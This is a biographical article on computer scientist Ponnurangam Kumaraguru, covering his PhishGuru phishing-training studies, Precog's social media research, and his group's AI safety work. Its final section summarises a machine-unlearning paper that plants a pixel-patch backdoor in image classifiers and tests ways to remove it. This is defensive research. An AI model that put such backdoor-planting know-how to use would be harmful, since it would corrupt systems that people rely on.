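# Ponnurangam Kumaraguru: career from Carnegie Mellon to IIIT Delhi and IIIT Hyderabad

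## The Carnegie Mellon doctorate and the PhishGuru training system

Ponnurangam Kumaraguru, who goes by "PK", is an Indian computer scientist whose research has moved from online fraud to social media and then to the safety of AI systems. According to *PK's Bio*, a page published by his research group, Precog, he is a professor of computer science at IIIT Hyderabad, president of ACM India (the Indian arm of the Association for Computing Machinery) and a visiting scientist at the Anusandhan National Research Foundation, a government body that funds research. He has worked at two institutes whose names share the initials IIIT. IIIT Hyderabad is the International Institute of Information Technology, where he worked before his doctorate and works now. IIIT Delhi is the Indraprastha Institute of Information Technology, a separate state university in New Delhi, where he joined the faculty in 2009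 and founded Precog.

### The route to Carnegie Mellon

Kumaraguru grew up in Chennai and took a job at SlashSupport, where he came across expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions. Jain (2022), in *Meet Prof. Ponnurangam Kumaraguru “PK”*, a profile for a research centre at IIT Madras, describes that job as a turning point. While at SlashSupport, Kumaraguru heard of Rajeev Sangal, a professor at IIIT Hyderabad, and quit to join him as a research scientist. In Hyderabad he met Raj Reddy, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, and in autumn 2004 he enrolled at Carnegie Mellon for a doctorate. This account fits the acknowledgements in his thesis, *PhishGuru* (2009), where he thanks Reddy for his trust, and Sangal and a SlashSupport colleague for steering him towards applied research.

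Kumaraguru's doctoral programme, Computation, Organizations and Society, was part of the School of Computer Science. He studied phishing, a type of fraud in which a message or website poses as a trusted party to obtain passwords, money or personal data. The programme's name suits the subject, which he described as a problem for education researchers, lawyers and organisations as much as for programmers. Lorrie Faith Cranor, whose laboratory at Carnegie Mellon studied why people struggle with security and privacy tools, advised him for five years and chaired the thesis committee. The other members were Jason Hong, Vincent Aleven, Rahul Tongia and Alessandro Acquisti. The thesis is dated 14 April 2009.

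Although only Kumaraguru's name is on the cover of the thesis, most of its experimental chapters largely reproduce papers he wrote with Cranor, Hong, Acquisti and various students. Cranor credited PhishGuru to "Ponnurangam Kumaraguru, Alessandro Acquisti and others" on her team in *Can Phishing Be Foiled?* (Scientific American, December 2008).

### How PhishGuru works

The three broad defences against phishing are software that removes attacks before anyone sees them, browser warnings, and teaching users to spot the fraud. Filters miss some messages and people ignore warnings, so Kumaraguru argued that teaching had to back up the other two. His team tested some of the many existing teaching materials by giving 14 people 15 minutes with four online tutorials, from eBay, Microsoft, the US Federal Trade Commission and a security education site. Participants judged ten websites before reading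 the tutorials and ten after. The share of phishing sites they took for genuine fell from 38% to 12%, but the share of genuine sites they took for phishing rose from 3% to 41%, so they had mostly become more suspicious of everything. Getting people to open such tutorials voluntarily was a separate problem, since the participants had read them in a laboratory with nothing else to do.

PhishGuru deals with the second problem by teaching people during their ordinary use of email, a method Kumaraguru called embedded training. A system administrator or training company sends an email that imitates a phishing message and gives an urgent reason to follow a link. Only people who click the link see the lesson, a one-page comic strip that warns of the risk they have just taken, shows how a phisher forges such a message, and lists a few precautions, such as typing the real web address into the browser.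 Kumaraguru called the instant after the click the "teachable moment". More simulated emails arrive over the following days or weeks, and the clicks on those measure how much the person has retained.

Early versions did not work. In a pilot with ten people, nine fell for the first phishing email and seven still fell for the last one, after two warnings. Almost everyone who saw a warning was confused about why it had appeared. In tests with paper prototypes, people who saw a warning after the fake login page no longer connected it with the link in the email, so the team changed the system to show the lesson as soon as someone clicked the link. The comic's adviser, also called PhishGuru, began as a man in a turban and became a fish after critics objected that he represented a particular ethnic group.

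Kumaraguru based the design on principles from learning science. The delivery uses two of them. The person makes the actual mistake (learning by doing), and the correction follows at once (immediate feedback). The comic strip uses four more. It alternates a definition of phishing with concrete steps (the conceptual-procedural principle) and keeps each picture next to its words (the contiguity principle). The characters speak conversationally, using "I" and "you" (personalization), and act out a story (the story-based agent principle).

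### The laboratory studies

The first test had 30 participants with little technical knowledge. Each played "Bobby Smith", an employee of an invented company, and worked through an inbox of 19 emails that included four phishing messages and two training messages. Ten people received the kind of security notices that online retailers send their customers. Another ten saw a page of text and annotated pictures when they clicked on a training email, and the last ten saw the comic strip.

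In the notices group, nine people fell for the first phishing email and nine for the last. The text-and-pictures group went from eight to seven, and the comic group from ten to three. Each group had ten people, so one person changed a group's rate by ten percentage points. The study took place in one sitting, so it could not measure whether people remembered the training later.

In the second study, the team separated the effect of the comic from the effect of its timing. Kumaraguru analysed results from 56 people in four groups of 14. One group saw the comic after clicking on a simulated phishing email. Another received the same comic as an ordinary email. A third got a message from a friend that mentioned phishing but gave no advice, and a control group got nothing. Everyone returned about a week later to go through a second inbox.

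At that second session, 64% of the embedded group recognised a phishing email similar to the one that had triggered their lesson, compared with 7% in each of the other three groups. The figures were the same for a phishing email with a different pretext. The groups did not differ significantly in how they handled legitimate emails with links, so the comic, unlike the online tutorials, had not made people suspicious of emails in general.

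In this study, people who had just been caught spent an average of 97 seconds on the comic, compared with 37 seconds for people who received it by email. Reading time correlated with later scores. The analysis left out seven participants who never looked at the training material, four of them from the embedded group, so the 64% applies only to people who saw the lesson.

### The two field studies

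In the laboratory, participants handled email as a fictional character, Bobby Smith, so losing his password had no real consequences. Kumaraguru's team next tested PhishGuru at a large Portuguese company, with 311 employees who worked on one floor of an office building. The team assigned 111 to a control group, 100 to see a generic comic and 100 to see a comic about spear phishing, meaning attacks tailored to the victim. It sent the training email on day 0 and test emails on days 2 and 7.

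On day 0, 42% of the generic group and 39% of the spear group clicked. The shares who clicked and then entered information were 15% and 12% on day 2, and 12% and 14% on day 7. Kumaraguru read this as evidence that the training worked and that its effect lasted a week. The control group's results weaken that conclusion, because 19% of its members gave information on day 2 and 15% on day 7 without any training, hardly more than in the training groups. The control group received no email on day 0, so its starting rate is unknown. The day-0 figures also count all clicks, while the later ones count only clicks followed by a disclosure.

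Kumaraguru's explanation is that employees talked and spread the lesson to one another. The comic was downloaded 95 times, according to the logs, although only 50 people had clicked on the training link. His explanation is plausible for people sharing a floor, but the result could also mean that the later emails were less tempting. (The count of 50 is odd, since 42% and 39% of two groups of 100 would make 81.) The test of legitimate email failed because only three employees in the study clicked on a genuine message about security policy.

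The second field study, at Carnegie Mellon in November and December 2008, is much stronger. The team wrote to 21,351 students, faculty and staff, recruited 515 volunteers, and randomly assigned them to a control group, a group that could receive one lesson on day 0, or a group that could receive lessons on days 0 and 14. Over 28 days everyone got seven simulated phishing emails and three legitimate emails from the university's security office. The team rotated the phishing emails through 21 schedules, so that on any day each one went to an equal number of people. Differences in difficulty between the emails therefore could not be mistaken for changes in behaviour, as they could have been in Portugal.

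| Group | People | Clicked, day 0 | Clicked, day 7 | Clicked, day 28 | Gave information, day 28 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control | 172 | 52.3% | 48.3% | 44.2% | 30.8% |
| One lesson | 172 | 51.7% | 34.9% | 23.8% | 17.4% |
| Two lessons | 171 | 45.0% | 30.4% | 25.6% | 17.5% |

The percentages cover everyone in each group, including people who never clicked on a training email and so never saw the comic. Among those who clicked on day 0, the share who clicked again on day 28 was 54.4% in the control group, 27.0% in the one-lesson group and 32.5% in the two-lesson group.

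A second lesson helped less clearly than the first. Among people who had clicked on both day 0 and day 14, 14.7% of those with two lessons gave information to the fake site on day 28, against 31.4% of those with one, though by then their click rates no longer differed significantly. The three groups did not differ significantly in their responses to the legitimate emails on any of the days tested. People aged 18 to 25 were the most vulnerable throughout, with 62% clicking on day 0 and 36% on day 28.

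The volunteers, 2.4% of the people invited, knew that they had joined a study, and its recruitment email had asked them to help protect the campus from identity theft. Blair, Cranor and Kumaraguru reported in *Results from “Help Us Protect the Carnegie Mellon Community from Identity Theft”* that the campus security office and help desks received 263 inquiries, most of them from people who had identified the study's emails as phishing.

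### The landing page and Anti-Phishing Phil

The training had two offshoots outside these experiments. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an international consortium against online fraud, adopted a version of the comic as a landing page. Providers that took down a real phishing site could redirect its visitors to this page instead of showing an error message. From October 2008 to March 2009, the page recorded 62,722 relevant hits. After excluding addresses with so few hits that they were probably tests, Kumaraguru estimated that at least 56,699 of these hits came from real people clicking on links to phishing sites.

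Steve Sheng, another of Cranor's students, led the development of Anti-Phishing Phil, a game about reading web addresses, according to Scientific American. The player steers a young fish among worms, each of which carries an address, and must eat those with genuine addresses and reject those with fake ones. In a laboratory test, 14 players mistook 34% of phishing sites for genuine ones before playing and 17% afterwards. Unlike readers of the online tutorials, they also made fewer mistakes about genuine sites. Kumaraguru described this difference using signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell two things apart (sensitivity) from their general readiness to raise the alarm (criterion). The game raised sensitivity from 0.93 to 2.02, while the tutorials significantly shifted only the criterion.

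An online trial drew 4,517 people, of whom 674 played the game and came back for a test a week later. The beginners among them improved most and kept the improvement. The thesis gives two versions of the fall in their false alarm rate, from 42% to 11% in the text and from 84% to 22% in the chart. The text's figures are probably percentages of all six websites in a test, and the chart's are percentages of the three genuine ones. The 674 were a slightly favourable sample, since people who returned had scored better straight after the game (89.1%) than people who did not (83.8%).

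### What larger trials found later

Embedded training became a standard commercial product, and researchers eventually tested it on entire workforces. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, reported a 15-month experiment by ETH Zurich with 14,773 employees of a large company in logistics, finance, transport and IT services. Employees who fell for a simulated email reached a web page with an explanation, tips, a video and quizzes, which they were free to close. The training made them more susceptible to phishing. One possible reason Lain and colleagues consider is that the exercise gave employees a false sense that the company's IT department was protecting them. Simple warnings on top of suspicious emails did help.

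*Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a smaller follow-up from the same group, reported slightly better results for training. The improvements were small, and people who got the training did no better than people who got only an email about the consequences of failing again. The benefit may come from reminding people that phishing exists.

The most informative trial comes from UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed eight monthly campaigns in 2023 that reached 19,789 employees. The centre had randomly assigned them to a control group, which saw an error page after clicking, or to one of four kinds of lesson. Each lesson was static or interactive, and generic or adapted to the email that had fooled the employee.

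Training lowered the odds of failing a simulation by 9.5% and the average failure rate by 1.7 percentage points. The choice of email mattered far more. Only 1.8% of recipients fell for a fake password notice from Outlook, while 30.8% fell for a fake change to the vacation policy. Annual security courses made no detectable difference. Mirian told KPBS, for *Study concludes cybersecurity training doesn’t work* (2025), that someone who had just taken the course was as likely to click as someone who had taken it many months before.

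San Diego's gap of 1.7 points appears to contradict Carnegie Mellon's gap of about 20 points on day 28, but the difference is partly due to how many people received a lesson. Only people who clicked were given one. At Carnegie Mellon, nearly half of the people in the training groups clicked on the first day, whereas a typical San Diego campaign caught about 10% of employees, so the San Diego average included many people who had received no lesson. This can't be the whole explanation, because 56% of the San Diego employees had clicked at least once by the end and the average effect was still small.

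Reading time probably explains more. In Kumaraguru's second laboratory study, people spent a minute and a half on the comic. In San Diego, the median visit to the lesson lasted ten seconds or less in every training group, and people completed only 24% of the sessions. Those who had completed an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of failing later. With the static pages, each additional completed lesson was associated with 18.5% higher odds of failing. Ho and colleagues caution that people who finish a lesson may differ from people who close it, so neither figure establishes the effect of the lessons themselves.

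They also criticise an earlier field study by Kumaraguru and others for lacking a true control group, because without one, better results could mean only that the later emails were less convincing. Both field studies in the thesis had control groups. The concern does apply to the before-and-after figures from Portugal, but the Carnegie Mellon study addressed it directly by rotating the emails.

The Zurich and San Diego trials did not test the PhishGuru comic or rely on volunteers. The Carnegie Mellon result is still good evidence that willing participants can learn from a short, well-timed lesson and remember it for four weeks. The later trials are a better guide for an employer deciding whether to buy embedded training for all staff, and they suggest that the benefit will be slight.

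### Wombat Security Technologies

By the time Kumaraguru submitted his thesis, a company called Wombat Security Technologies was already turning PhishGuru and Anti-Phishing Phil into products. In their slides, Blair and colleagues name three Carnegie Mellon faculty members, Cranor, Hong and Norman Sadeh, as its founders, and do not include Kumaraguru. According to his older home page at IIIT Delhi, his anti-phishing research "has contributed in creating a start-up company", and Precog uses nearly the same words today.

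Kumaraguru's thesis gave Wombat a tested method, the comic strips and evidence that a sales team could show to customers. According to a footnote in the thesis, he was then helping Wombat build an automated version of the entire system. Jain calls him an integral part of the company but adds that industry was not his calling. He returned to India for the faculty post at IIIT Delhi. Wombat was sold in March 2018 for 225 million US dollars, according to Precog, almost nine years after he finished the thesis.

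## The IIIT Delhi years and the founding of Precog

Kumaraguru joined IIIT Delhi in August 2009, four months after the date on his thesis, and stayed for almost twelve years. The institute was young and celebrated its fifth anniversary in November 2013. His research there moved from phishing emails to social media posts.

### Posts and dates

Records of his rank differ. IRINS's *Dr Ponnurangam Kumaraguru*, a profile from the Indian researcher database Vidwan, lists him as associate professor from August 2009 to July 2019, and as professor from then until May 2021. UMBC Ebiquity's *Ponnurangam Kumaraguru*, a page from a laboratory in Maryland that worked with him, lists him as an assistant professor. It mentions his committee work for 2013 conferences, so it probably dates from about then. His older home page, *Ponnurangam Kumaraguru (“PK”)*, gives his title as associate professor beside a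 CV dated August 2012, but he may have changed the title later without replacing the CV. He probably started as an assistant professor, in which case the Vidwan profile merges two ranks.

The date of his full professorship is also uncertain. Vidwan lists it as July 2019, but Precog announced the promotion on its news page that November. The promotion may have been backdated, or someone may have confused it with Kumaraguru's appointment as associate dean of student affairs, which was also in July.

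He also held the Hemant Bharat Ram Faculty Research Fellowship, according to UMBC Ebiquity and SWAYAM, the Indian government's platform for online courses. *Ponnurangam Kumaraguru*, a biography from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, describes him as founding head of the institute's Cybersecurity Education and Research Centre. Precog posted pictures of the centre's inauguration in January 2014. In November 2015 he became chief investigator for IIIT Delhi's share of a five-year government programme in security education, worth about US$14.7 million across some 40 institutes. He continued the teaching side of his doctorate in workshops on using social media safely, one of which drew 260 school teachers and counsellors.

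### How Precog began and how it works

According to Jain, Kumaraguru took the name Precog from the film *Minority Report*, in which "precogs" foresee murders. The group celebrated its eighth birthday in January 2019 and its tenth in January 2021, which implies that it began in January 2011, but it was already at work by mid-2010. Its news page uses the name in June 2010, for a research grant, and in July 2010, when 15 undergraduates finished a summer internship.

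Some later profiles, such as IIT Madras' *Ponnurangam Kumaraguru (PK)*, place Precog's founding at IIIT Hyderabad. The evidence for Delhi is much stronger, because UMBC Ebiquity, SWAYAM and IAPP all placed the group at IIIT Delhi while he still worked there. The IIT Madras profile probably just gives the group's current location.

The June 2010 grant came from Canada's International Development Research Centre and paid for a study of Indian attitudes to privacy, with the campaign group Privacy International. Other money came from the Indian government, the US National Science Foundation and Indian industry bodies. The projects Kumaraguru led were worth about 20 million rupees in total according to UMBC Ebiquity, and about 25 million according to IAPP. He also co-led a European Union project of about 5.3 million euros.

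SMSAssassin, an early project against spam text messages, shows how the group worked. According to Precog's *Usable Security*, the public forwarded their spam to a phone number, and the team used machine learning to build a filter that accounted for each user's preferences. Kuldeep Yadav, a doctoral student, led the work with help from undergraduates. The team published a paper in 2011 and tried the system with volunteers.

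Later projects mostly took their data from social networks. Students collected posts, labelled a sample by hand, and trained a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) or measured patterns of behaviour. They published the results and often released a tool. PhishAri, which flagged phishing links on Twitter, became a Chrome browser extension in February 2012, and Facebook Inspector did a similar job for malicious Facebook posts in 2015. In a talk notice for RBCDSAI, a data science centre at IIT Madras, Kumaraguru wrote that much of the group's research was publicly available as tools, online services or data sets.

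### TweetCred

The group's best-documented tool from these years is a browser extension that put a credibility score from 1 to 7 beside each tweet in a user's timeline. In *TweetCred*, Gupta, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2014) presented it as a way to help people during disasters and attacks, when rumours spread quickly. Aditi Gupta was one of Precog's first doctoral students, and the other two co-authors worked at the Qatar Computing Research Institute. The score estimates whether a reader would believe a tweet, which is how they defined credibility, so a false but believable tweet can score highly.

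The training data came from six events of 2013, including the Boston Marathon bombing, Typhoon Haiyan and a cyclone in India. The team collected about 10 million tweets and randomly selected roughly 500 from each event. Three paid annotators in the United States reviewed each tweet. They first decided whether it contained information about the event, and 45% of the tweets did. They then rated 52% of those informative tweets "definitely credible", 35% "seems credible" and 13% "definitely incredible".

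Gupta and colleagues turned these answers into grades:

| Grade | Kind of tweet |
| --- | --- |
| 5 | Informative and definitely credible |
| 4 | Informative and seems credible |
| 3 | Informative and definitely incredible |
| 2 | About the event, but with no information |
| 1 | Unrelated to the event |

The scale mixes credibility with usefulness in a crisis, so a tweet that nobody believed ranked above a sincere message of sympathy. Mixing the two caused trouble once people used the tool on ordinary tweets.

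The model worked from 45 features that a computer could obtain quickly for a single tweet, such as its length, its links, its retweets and its author's follower count. The most useful were mainly superficial properties of the text, starting with whether it contained the word "via". The team compared four methods of learning to rank tweets, using a standard measure called discounted cumulative gain. For the first *n* tweets in a ranking it is:

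DCG@n = Σ (2^grade − 1) / log₂(1 + i), summed over positions i = 1 to n

A grade-5 tweet adds 31 points in first place but 15.5 in third, so a method scores higher when it puts the best tweets at the top. Dividing the total by the score of a perfect ranking gives a result between 0 and 1.

The team chose SVM-rank, which learns from pairs of tweets which of the two should rank higher. It trained much faster than the other methods, and they planned to retrain it on users' feedback. For the top 100 tweets it scored 0.72, against 0.76 for the best method, but for the top 25 it came last, with 0.40 against 0.68. The team describes its accuracy as a close second, which is true only for the top 100.

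Between 27 April and 31 July 2014, 1,127 people used TweetCred, which scored about 5.4 million tweets. It returned a score within six seconds for 82% of users. Users could click to agree or disagree with a score, and 263 did so, on 1,273 tweets. They agreed with 40% of the scores, or 63% if a difference of one or two points counts as agreement.

These figures are a poor measure of accuracy, as feedback covered only about one score in 4,000 and people are more likely to click when a score annoys them. The direction of the complaints is more informative. Users thought the score was too low for 49% of the rated tweets and too high for 11%. Gupta and colleagues suspected that the cause was the grading scale, which penalised anything unrelated to a crisis. They compared tweets about the Ukraine conflict, tornadoes in the United States and an earthquake in Mexico with a random sample, and the crisis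 tweets scored higher. One user complained of low ratings for people they knew to be credible. TweetCred could not take into account whom a particular reader trusted, and it also scored jokes and opinions, for which a credibility rating makes little sense.

### The selfie deaths

The "Killfie" study brought the group far more publicity. In *Me, Myself and My Killfie*, Lamba, Bharadhwaj and colleagues (2016) counted people who had died while taking selfies and then tried to detect dangerous selfies automatically. Hemank Lamba, a former IIIT Delhi undergraduate, was by then at Carnegie Mellon.

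The team searched the web for news reports and kept those from heavily visited websites. They counted any death that would not have happened if nobody had been taking a selfie, including the deaths of bystanders and would-be rescuers. They found 127 deaths from March 2014 to September 2016, of which 76 were in India, nine in Pakistan and eight in the United States. About three-quarters of the dead were men, and at least 86 were under 25. Falls from heights were the most common cause, but more of the group accidents involved water. In one, seven people drowned in an Indian lake after their boat tipped during a selfie.

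The count depends on which deaths journalists chose to report. *Don't let a selfie be the end of you* (2025), from the Boston broadcaster GBH, makes this point and adds that India has the world's largest population. Population cannot explain the whole gap, since the study found only four deaths in China, but differences in reporting might explain much of it. Recorded deaths rose from 15 in 2014 to 73 in the first nine months of 2016, and growing press interest in selfie deaths could account for part of that rise.

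For the second half of the study, the team collected 138,496 tweets with hashtags such as #selfie and #dangerousselfie. About 91,000 had images, and a first classifier, with 88% accuracy, picked out some 62,000 real selfies. The danger classifier then used three kinds of information:

- The text of the tweet.
- The content of the image.
- The place where the user had posted it, if known.

Altitude alone was of little use, because a whole city can stand safely on a plateau. The team instead sampled points around each location and looked for large differences in height, which suggest a cliff or steep slope. On 3,155 selfies that people had labelled, the classifier was right 73% of the time. Images were the most informative single source, and the best combination was images and location.

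*From Camera to Deathbed* (Lamba, Bharadhwaj and colleagues, 2017) raised the count to 137 deaths by December 2016. With about 6,000 labelled selfies, accuracy rose to 82%, and this time the best classifier used all three kinds of information. The labels recorded only whether a photograph looked dangerous, so the classifier could not estimate anyone's actual chance of being hurt. Only 6,842 of the 62,000 selfies in the first study had location data.

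The group turned the research into an Android app, Saftie, in June 2017. KQED, a Californian broadcaster, reported that the app messaged users when they came near dangerous spots, including the sites of the 127 deaths. Lamba had already told Carnegie Mellon University that such an app might backfire by giving risk-takers something to boast about. Neither classifier test tracked what users did after receiving a warning, which a study would have to do to find out whether warnings prevent deaths.

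Lamba and colleagues had already mentioned Mumbai's 16 no-selfie zones in their 2016 paper, so the police did not create them in response to it. GBH nevertheless presents the zones, which it describes as accident-prone, as a sign of how seriously India took the report. It also credits the study to Cornell University, which had no part in it. A clearer sign of official attention is that India's transport minister, Nitin Gadkari, referred to the research in a July 2017 speech, according to Precog.

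### Elections and COVID-19

Precog analysed Twitter during the 2013 Delhi election and the 2014 and 2019 national elections. In 2019 it published results after each phase of voting, and on counting day it collected 407,083 tweets from 119,314 users. Newspapers often treated the results as a contest, with headlines about who was winning the battle of hashtags. The counts are weak evidence about how India voted, because they measure attention only among people who tweet and some of the accounts were automated, a problem the group studied separately.

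In spring 2020 Kumaraguru worked with Tavpritesh Sethi, a clinician and data scientist at IIIT Delhi, on an app called WashKaro. The name combines WASH, short for water, sanitation and hygiene, with "karo", Hindi for "do". *A Machine Learning Application for Raising WASH Awareness* (2020) describes how the app matched each day's news with guidance from the World Health Organization and presented it in Hindi as audio and video. The app also had a symptom checker and a chatbot named Satya, Hindi for "truth". Delhi's government appointed both men to its technology group for COVID-19.

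### Government use of the group's technology

In 2018 the Indian news site Scroll.in reported on a monitoring tool called the Advanced Application for Social Media Analytics (AASMA). IIIT Delhi had built it around 2013 and 2014 with money from the ministry for information technology, and Scroll.in named Kumaraguru as the developer. According to a police planning note seen by the site, AASMA collects live posts from Twitter, Facebook, YouTube, Flickr and Google+, sorts them into positive and negative, identifies "top users", tracks locations and sends alerts to the authorities. Precog had covered the same five networks in its public summaries of riots and bombings in 2013, so AASMA probably grew out of that work.

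The broadest claims about AASMA's use come from its makers, who had an interest in showing demand for it. IIIT Delhi stated in its annual report for 2016–17 that more than 40 state and central government departments had deployed AASMA by April 2017 and that another 75 had asked for it. Kumaraguru wrote in his CV that the armed forces had also requested it.

However, Business Standard's *From New Delhi to Patna, govt is watching your social media* provides independent evidence, based on government figures obtained through a right-to-information request. The home ministry and several state police departments had installed AASMA at 61 locations, and law enforcement agencies were installing it at 59 more. The Hans India (2016) had earlier reported that the national police research bureau planned "social media labs" around the tool, though the newspaper credited it to IIT Delhi, a different institute.

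There is much less support for a related claim that the National Security Council Secretariat planned to use Kumaraguru's tracking software in a media analytics centre. The Indian Express reported in February 2016, relying partly on unnamed sources, that the centre would use the software to classify posts and examine their writers' past opinions. Sinha repeated the report in *Social Media Monitoring*, a paper for the Centre for Internet and Society, but Scroll.in found no later public information about the proposal.

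It is harder to establish how agencies use AASMA than whether they have it. The police bureau argued that studying the flow of information online would help officers investigate crime and gather intelligence. The planning note also mentions "sensitive issues and protests", which worries critics. Sinha told Scroll.in that tracking individuals would chill free speech, and argues in the paper that such software often misreads sarcasm and context, so a harmless post could bring someone under suspicion. Raman Jit Singh Chima of Access Now, a digital rights group, said that mass collection of public posts is still surveillance and needs authorisation, oversight and a remedy for people it harms.

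Neither the ministry nor the institute answered Scroll.in's questions about users, purposes and oversight. Kumaraguru, whose group had surveyed Indians about their privacy, did not reply when the site asked how he would prevent misuse.

### Teaching and early students

Kumaraguru taught a course called Privacy and Security in Online Social Media at IIIT Delhi and at the Federal University of Minas Gerais in Brazil. In 2016 he put it on NPTEL, a government-funded programme of online university courses. The fourth edition opened for registration in December 2019, and a seventh followed in January 2023, after his move to Hyderabad. By October 2018, this course and his NPTEL introduction to human-computer interaction had together passed 100,000 views, although views are a poor measure of how many people finished.

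The course also brought in students from outside the institute. Dipjyoti Bisharad, an undergraduate at an engineering college in Assam, was among the top performers in the autumn 2016 edition. In an account that Precog published, Kumaraguru described interviewing him for an internship while Bisharad moved his phone around to find a better connection. Bisharad spent the summer of 2017 with the group and later took a master's degree at Georgia Tech.

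Aditi Gupta and Paridhi Jain, who joined in July 2010, became Precog's first two doctoral graduates. Gupta defended her thesis on misinformation in 2015, and Jain, who worked on linking one person's accounts across several networks, defended hers in 2016. Niharika Sachdeva, who studied how Indian police forces used social media, and Prateek Dewan, who worked on malicious Facebook content, followed in 2017.

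Several undergraduates went on to research careers elsewhere. Lamba completed a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in 2019, and Kanika Narang completed one at the University of Illinois in 2020. Ashwin Rajadesingan, who helped build PhishAri, won a Facebook doctoral fellowship in 2020 and was a professor by the end of 2022. Most of this comes from Precog's news page, where a student who left without a degree would be unlikely to appear. Megha Arora, a co-author of the selfie study, went to Carnegie Mellon for a master's degree in 2016. In 2022 she made a gift to support students doing research in computational social science, the study of social behaviour through large digital data sets.

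## The move to IIIT Hyderabad and the turn to AI safety research

Kumaraguru moved from Delhi to Hyderabad gradually. His IIIT Delhi professorship ended in May 2021, according to IRINS, but by then he had been working with students at IIIT Hyderabad for almost three years. His research also changed gradually, from social media to legal documents and then to AI safety.

### The sabbatical and the professorship

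Precog co-organised a summer school at IIIT Hyderabad in July 2017, and Kumaraguru became a visiting associate professor in the institute's Language Technologies Research Center afterwards, probably in 2018. IIIT Hyderabad's *Dr. Santosh Nannuru*, a page of staff news named after another recruit, lists him in the post. The page is undated, but it also reports the arrival of a counsellor, which appears in the institute's *jan2018 newsletter* (2018).

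Two students' accounts place Kumaraguru's sabbatical at IIIT Hyderabad from about mid-2018 to mid-2019. In Precog's *Journey with PK*, posted in June 2019, Kanay Gupta wrote of working with him for close to a year during the sabbatical. Another student, in Precog's *My journey with the Ponguru*, described a one-year sabbatical that fell in her final year. Kumaraguru taught a course on big data and policing during this period.

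Kumaraguru kept his Hyderabad students after returning to Delhi. Arpita Chandra defended her master's thesis at IIIT Hyderabad in October 2019, and Shreya Jain defended hers in July 2020. By November 2020, Precog was announcing jobs and internships for students from both institutes. Supervision was often remote during the pandemic. One student who joined while Kumaraguru was still at IIIT Delhi wrote on Precog's blog that they had worked with him for over two years and met him in person only once.

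IIIT Hyderabad later announced that he had joined the same language centre as a professor, but the notice had an unfilled placeholder for the month and year. He most likely started in mid-2021, soon after the Delhi post ended. The institute listed his research areas as cybersecurity, privacy, social computing and computational social science, but did not yet include AI safety.

### From court documents to AI safety

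The group's early work at Hyderabad included building and testing language tools for Indian courts. In February 2022 ACL, a leading conference on language processing, accepted the group's paper on a collection of Hindi legal documents. That July, Arnav Kapoor defended a master's thesis on predicting bail decisions from Hindi case files. A program that learns from past bail decisions can also learn any prejudice in them. *Are Models Trained on Indian Legal Data Fair?* examines this problem, and was accepted by a symposium on AI and law that Kumaraguru hosted in Hyderabad in February 2023. By October 2024 the group had written a paper on whether large language models were accurate and fair enough for use in Indian law.

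In November 2022 Jain still described Kumaraguru's main interest as using AI to study society, with fake news, the judiciary and text that mixes languages as examples. Around that time, Kumaraguru's student Shashwat Goel began working on a safety topic, machine unlearning, which is the removal of the influence of chosen training data or knowledge from a trained model without retraining it from the start. In March 2023 Precog reported that researchers at Google Brain had cited a paper by Goel on how to test unlearning methods. That August, Goel went to Berkeley for the ML Alignment Theory Scholars programme, which trains people in AI safety research.

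Kumaraguru then gave talks on responsible AI in October and November 2023, and in December he announced a spring course, Responsible & Safe AI Systems. Its topics included bias, artificial general intelligence and adversarial robustness, which is a model's resistance to inputs designed to fool it. The course ended with a public poster session in April 2024. A summer school on the same subject in June drew over 100 participants, according to Precog. The student research came at least nine months before the course and probably did more to set the group's new direction.

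Kumaraguru describes his aims in the abstract of his lecture "Talk Zero", which Precog publishes with his biography. He writes that safety, robustness and alignment matter more as AI systems become more capable and more widely used. (Alignment means getting a system to pursue what its developers or users intend.) He divides the group's safety research into oversight, interpretability, representation learning and unlearning. He notes at the end that he used ChatGPT to polish the abstract. In *LLMs/LVMs*, a February 2025 seminar at IIIT Hyderabad, Kumaraguru (2025) covered the pitfalls of language models and ways to make them forget content.

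These are practical aims, and he does not rank the dangers of AI or argue for a particular view of catastrophic risk. The label is also broad, since the abstract includes papers on continual learning and knowledge graphs that are only loosely related to safety. He still offers lectures on selfie deaths, elections and social media privacy, and the group continues to study conversations that switch between languages.

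### Corrective machine unlearning

*Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024) best shows the new direction. In it, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues asked what a developer can do after discovering that part of a model's training data is wrong or has been tampered with. Goel and Ameya Prabhu of Oxford contributed equally as lead authors, and Kumaraguru is fourth of the five authors. A grant through the alignment scholars programme paid for Goel's work on the paper. His master's thesis at IIIT Hyderabad, defended in May 2024, was also on unlearning.

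Most earlier research on unlearning was about privacy. When a person asks a company to delete their data, the company knows exactly what to remove. Retraining the model from scratch on everything else gives the ideal result but is slow, so researchers have mainly looked for faster ways to approximate it. With bad data, nobody has a full list of what to remove. A developer who checks a random sample of a huge data set will find only a fraction of the bad items, and a model retrained without those items will still learn from the rest.

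Goel and colleagues define the problem with two sets. S_m is all the manipulated data, and S_f is the part that the developer has identified. The fraction identified is:

α = |S_f| / |S_m|

They score a method on corrected accuracy, the share of right answers on inputs that the manipulation affects, and retained accuracy, the share on all other inputs. A good method raises corrected accuracy even when α is small, without changing retained accuracy.

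The experiments used two standard sets of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and two kinds of damage. In the poisoning test, the team added a small patch of white pixels to the bottom right of some training images and relabelled all of them as one class. A model trained on these images learns a backdoor, meaning that it gives the attacker's chosen answer whenever the patch appears. In the confusion test, the team swapped the labels of half the images in each of two similar classes, such as cats and dogs. The manipulated images made up 1% of the training data, except in the CIFAR-10 confusion test, which needed 10% to show a clear effect. The team varied α from 10% to 100% and tried five methods.

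| Method | How it works | Poisoning | Confused labels | Change in retained accuracy (CIFAR-10, poisoning) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retraining | Starts again without the identified data | No gain below 80% identified | Improves steadily as α rises | +0.75 points |
| Catastrophic Forgetting | Continues training on the remaining data | Poor | Better than Scrub | +0.97 |
| Selective Synaptic Dampening | Shrinks weights that matter most to the identified data | Works with 10% identified | No gain | −8.94 |
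| Bad Teacher | Makes answers on the identified data random | Poor | Poor | +0.29 |
| Scrub | Pushes the model away from its old answers on the identified data | Better than Catastrophic Forgetting | Worse than Catastrophic Forgetting | +0.69 |

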